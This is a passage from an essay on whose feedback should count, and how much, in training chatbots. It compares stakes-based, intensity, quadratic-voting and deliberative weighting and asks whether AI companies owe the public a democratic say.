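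Someone still has to measure the stakes, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey say requires a theory of justice, and reasonable people disagree about justice. For example, some may think a believer has a real stake in a chatbot's jokes about religion, while others may think the believer is only annoyed by them. A developer who decides this has settled part of the dispute before anyone votes. Even people who agree that those affected should have a say disagree about how much say each person should get. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights face serious objections, and propose a different criterion.

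Some people with the most at stake may be unable to rate anything. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the votes of people who can't represent themselves to trustees who are likely to understand their interests. Conitzer and colleagues similarly suggest that others may need to speak for small children when developers collect feedback. Adults who rate answers written for seven-year-olds are already acting as trustees.

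### Strong feelings and low expectations

Brighouse and Fleurbaey stress that feeling strongly about something doesn't entitle a person to more power. This is a serious problem for intensity weighting, because it relies on raters' reports of how strongly they feel. A football fan may be furious at a joke about his team even though he has nothing to lose from it.

Weighting by intensity gives fanatics extra power even if they report their feelings honestly. Suppose ten people want a chatbot to refuse to explain contraception to anyone, with a strength of 10 each, and forty want it to explain, with a strength of 2 each. The opponents win by 100 to 80. If votes were in proportion to stakes, the opponents would have much less power, since other people's questions about contraception hardly affect them. They might reply that they have a stake in the kind of society they live in. Brighouse and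 Fleurbaey would presumably answer that what a person thinks or learns is mainly that person's own business.

Ignoring intensity also has dangers. *Voting Squared*, a proposal by Posner and Weyl to use quadratic voting in politics, warns that a majority can systematically take wealth and resources from others. Marginal Revolution's *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (2015) discusses their example of same-sex marriage, in which a minority that cares intensely could buy enough votes to win. The same rule would also help a minority that cared intensely about preventing other people's marriages. The number of votes someone buys doesn't show whether they are defending their own life or trying to control someone else's. The post also objects, more broadly, that economists' idea of efficiency is too narrow a standard for politics.

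People may also report weak feelings about things that matter a lot to them. Someone who has been poor or mistreated for a long time may have learned not to expect much. Suppose a blind user who has always had terrible image descriptions reports only a slight preference, with a strength of 1, for a good description over a bad one. A sighted user who is used to excellent service rates a trivial improvement at 3. A developer who weights feedback by these numbers gives the sighted user three times as much weight.

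Measuring stakes directly might correct this, but it could mean overruling people about their own lives. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention women who support decisions that keep them subordinate, a case they call particularly difficult and don't resolve. A developer could at least let people try both versions for a few weeks before asking how much the difference matters, since some may never have experienced the better one.

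### Bought votes and equal budgets

When people buy quadratic votes with real money, the rich have an advantage. The harm depends on whether rich and poor people want different things. If their preferences are similar, the extra votes of the rich go to both sides and tend to cancel out. Quadratic voting can then produce more welfare than majority rule.

If rich and poor people are on opposite sides, the distortion can be large. Suppose a fraction α of voters are rich, and a dollar is worth k times as much to a poor person as to a rich one. To maximize total welfare, the poor should win whenever each of them cares more than α / (1 − α) times as much as each rich person. Under quadratic voting, they win only if each of them cares more than kα / (1 − α) times as much.

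With 20% of voters rich and k = 8, the poor should win if each of them cares more than a quarter as much as each rich voter, but under quadratic voting they win only if each cares more than twice as much. Majority rule lets the poor win regardless, which is right between those two thresholds but wrong below a quarter, where the rich lose more welfare than the poor gain.

Another objection doesn't depend on the results. A public decision applies to everybody, so people can reasonably demand an equal opportunity to influence it, whereas a rich person who buys a bigger car doesn't determine what everyone else drives. Dividing the money raised by the vote among all the voters would compensate poorer people financially, but they would still have less influence.

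Supporters of quadratic voting can answer both objections by giving everyone the same number of credits. This fits the idea behind *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* that each person's opinion should have equal weight, even when there are many issues to decide. Equal credits also limit the influence of fanatics, who have no more to spend than anyone else.

But equal credits don't guarantee equal power if someone else writes the list of issues. Suppose 75 people care equally about ten issues, while another 25 care about only one of them. Each person in the majority casts √(100/10), or about 3.2, votes on every issue, for a total of 237 votes per issue. Each person in the minority casts ten votes on that one issue, for a total of 250, so the minority wins it.

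If the developer splits that issue into four questions, making 13 in all, minority members can cast only five votes apiece on each of the four, for a total of 125 per question. The majority casts 208 per question and wins all four, even though everyone still has 100 credits and the same opinions.

Equal credits also can't satisfy people who want influence to depend on how much each person has at stake, since a person with a nut allergy gets as many credits as someone who will never suffer from a bad answer.

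### Whose reasons count in a discussion

Critics of deliberation weighting ask whether everyone gets a fair hearing in the discussion, and why people who weren't there should accept the result.

In 1997, the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that deliberation favors those who already know how to sound reasonable. People tend to listen to speakers who are calm, articulate and able to present their interests as the common good, and educated people have had more practice at this. She cited research on American juries, in which men spoke more than women and people of higher status had more influence. Sanders wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to turn it into a general argument.

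The philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished between keeping people out of a discussion and letting them in without taking them seriously. Random selection can prevent people from being kept out, but it can't ensure that they are taken seriously once included. Young thought that stories, emotional language, greetings and acknowledgment belong in public discussion alongside formal arguments.

Suppose a group of raters discusses how frank a chatbot should be about assisted dying. One makes a tidy argument about personal autonomy. Another describes how relatives pressured her dying mother. A moderator who asks everyone for principles might treat the story as a digression, although it reveals a danger the first argument leaves out. Anthropic's early practice of choosing raters for the sophistication of their writing could have a similar effect.

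Fishkin designed Deliberative Polls partly to prevent such problems. Participants give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, so they don't have to agree with the group or win an argument. Data from past polls support this defense, since they show no routine movement towards the views of advantaged members. But these data can't show whether the group ever heard the story about the dying mother.

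### Deferring to a panel

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving a small panel power over everyone else, even if its discussions are fair. Her argument can be put like this:

1. Citizens should be able to see the rules they live under as ones they could accept for good reasons.
2. Discussion changes the panel's opinions, so they no longer match those of the public.
3. People outside the panel haven't followed its reasoning, so they can't tell whether they would have sided with its majority or its minority.
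4. So requiring them to accept its decision is asking for blind deference.

In the earlier example, a developer with 1,000 raters picks 100 to discuss assisted dying. Of those 100, 40 prefer the frank answer before the discussion and 55 prefer it afterward. If nobody moved the other way, 15 of the 60 who preferred the cautious answer changed their minds and 45 didn't. Based on these results, a rater outside the panel who prefers the cautious answer should expect that she would still prefer it after the discussion. The panel's majority view may therefore be a bad guide to what she would think, even if it is a good guide to what the whole pool would decide.

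Fishkin replies that the panel's conclusions don't have to bind anyone. They show what the public would think under good conditions, which gives them what he calls recommending force. Everyone also had the same chance of being chosen. The opinions people hold without discussion aren't necessarily more their own than the ones they reach through it, since they may come from an advertisement or a misleading headline. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman also proposed a national holiday on which all citizens could deliberate before an election.

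As a practical compromise, the developer could treat the result as a recommendation, show the panel's arguments to the other 900 raters, let them judge the answers again, and count each of the 1,000 people once. The frank answer would win if 86 of the 540 outsiders who preferred the cautious one changed their minds. That is about one in six, compared with one in four on the panel. The arguments could therefore be considerably less persuasive in writing than in person and still change the result, without anyone having to defer to the panel.

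If the developer counts only the panel's votes, deliberation weighting comes close to what Brennan calls the enfranchisement lottery, in which citizens chosen at random study the issues and only they may vote. Brennan classes this as a form of epistocracy. But it avoids one of Estlund's objections to Mill, because nobody has to claim that those chosen were wiser than their neighbors beforehand.

### Whether a company owes anyone a vote

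The arguments so far depend on the public having a right to decide how an AI model behaves. That right is open to question because most chatbots belong to private companies, and people don't expect to vote on other private work, such as the plot of a novel.

In 2023, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued against calls to democratize AI by involving more people in more decisions about it. He thinks these calls don't respond to a real need for democratic legitimacy. Governments need legitimacy because they make laws and force people to obey them, and a company choosing its chatbot's tone does neither. He also argues that public participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions, that it takes time and money many people can't spare, and that participants can have moral blind spots. He would rather make the government bodies that oversee AI more democratic.

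Companies can also appeal to their property rights. Coyne says that developers have an interest in their reputation, and perhaps a free-speech interest in how their models talk to users. He considers these interests a fairly strong reason to let developers decide questions of style, and a weaker reason on other matters. Company control also makes it clearer who is responsible when a model does harm. If a panel of raters had insisted on frank answers about drugs and someone died, the company could try to blame the panel.

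Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that the freedom to leave is a real form of power, but they think it can replace a say only in large, anonymous groups and on fairly simple matters. That limits the case for relying on users' freedom to switch chatbots instead of giving them a vote. A company can infer from a canceled subscription that a user was unhappy, but not whether the user found the feedback too blunt, the medical advice too cautious or the price too high.

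Other people can't leave at all. An employee may have to use whichever model the employer has bought. A job applicant may never learn that a model summarized her application. Voters who never use a chatbot still have to live with the result of an election in which other voters may have relied on one to learn about the candidates. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT each week, so a single rule about political answers could affect many voters.

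This is a better argument for public control than the number of users alone. A popular novelist may have millions of readers, but those readers can easily choose another book, and the novelist doesn't answer their questions about where to vote or what a tax law means. The public's claim is stronger when people depend on a model for something important and can't avoid its effects. It is stronger still if a government uses the model to help decide who gets a benefit, because the state then enforces the result.

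Coyne leaves a chatbot's tone to the developer but wants binding public input on whether the chatbot takes a stance on disputed political questions. If the company can still overrule its raters on such questions, weighting their feedback equally doesn't give them political equality.

Raters have a separate claim as workers. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think employees should have more power within companies, partly because leaving a job can be very costly. This would support giving raters a say over their pay, quotas and how much disturbing material they have to read, but not a larger say than anyone else over what a chatbot tells the public about abortion.

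Even if the public has a strong claim to a say in how AI behaves, developers don't have to weight everyone's feedback equally in training. A legislature could require chatbots to give accurate information about elections and let the company decide their tone. Citizens would have an equal vote in choosing the legislators, and the company could give more weight to raters who know more about election law to help the model comply.

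But a national legislature doesn't represent users in other countries. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle suggests that each country should decide the matters that mainly affect its own people, such as how a chatbot explains local voting rules. For decisions with worldwide effects, they favor some kind of world government. There isn't one, so a company that trains one model for many countries has to decide how much weight to give the people in each.
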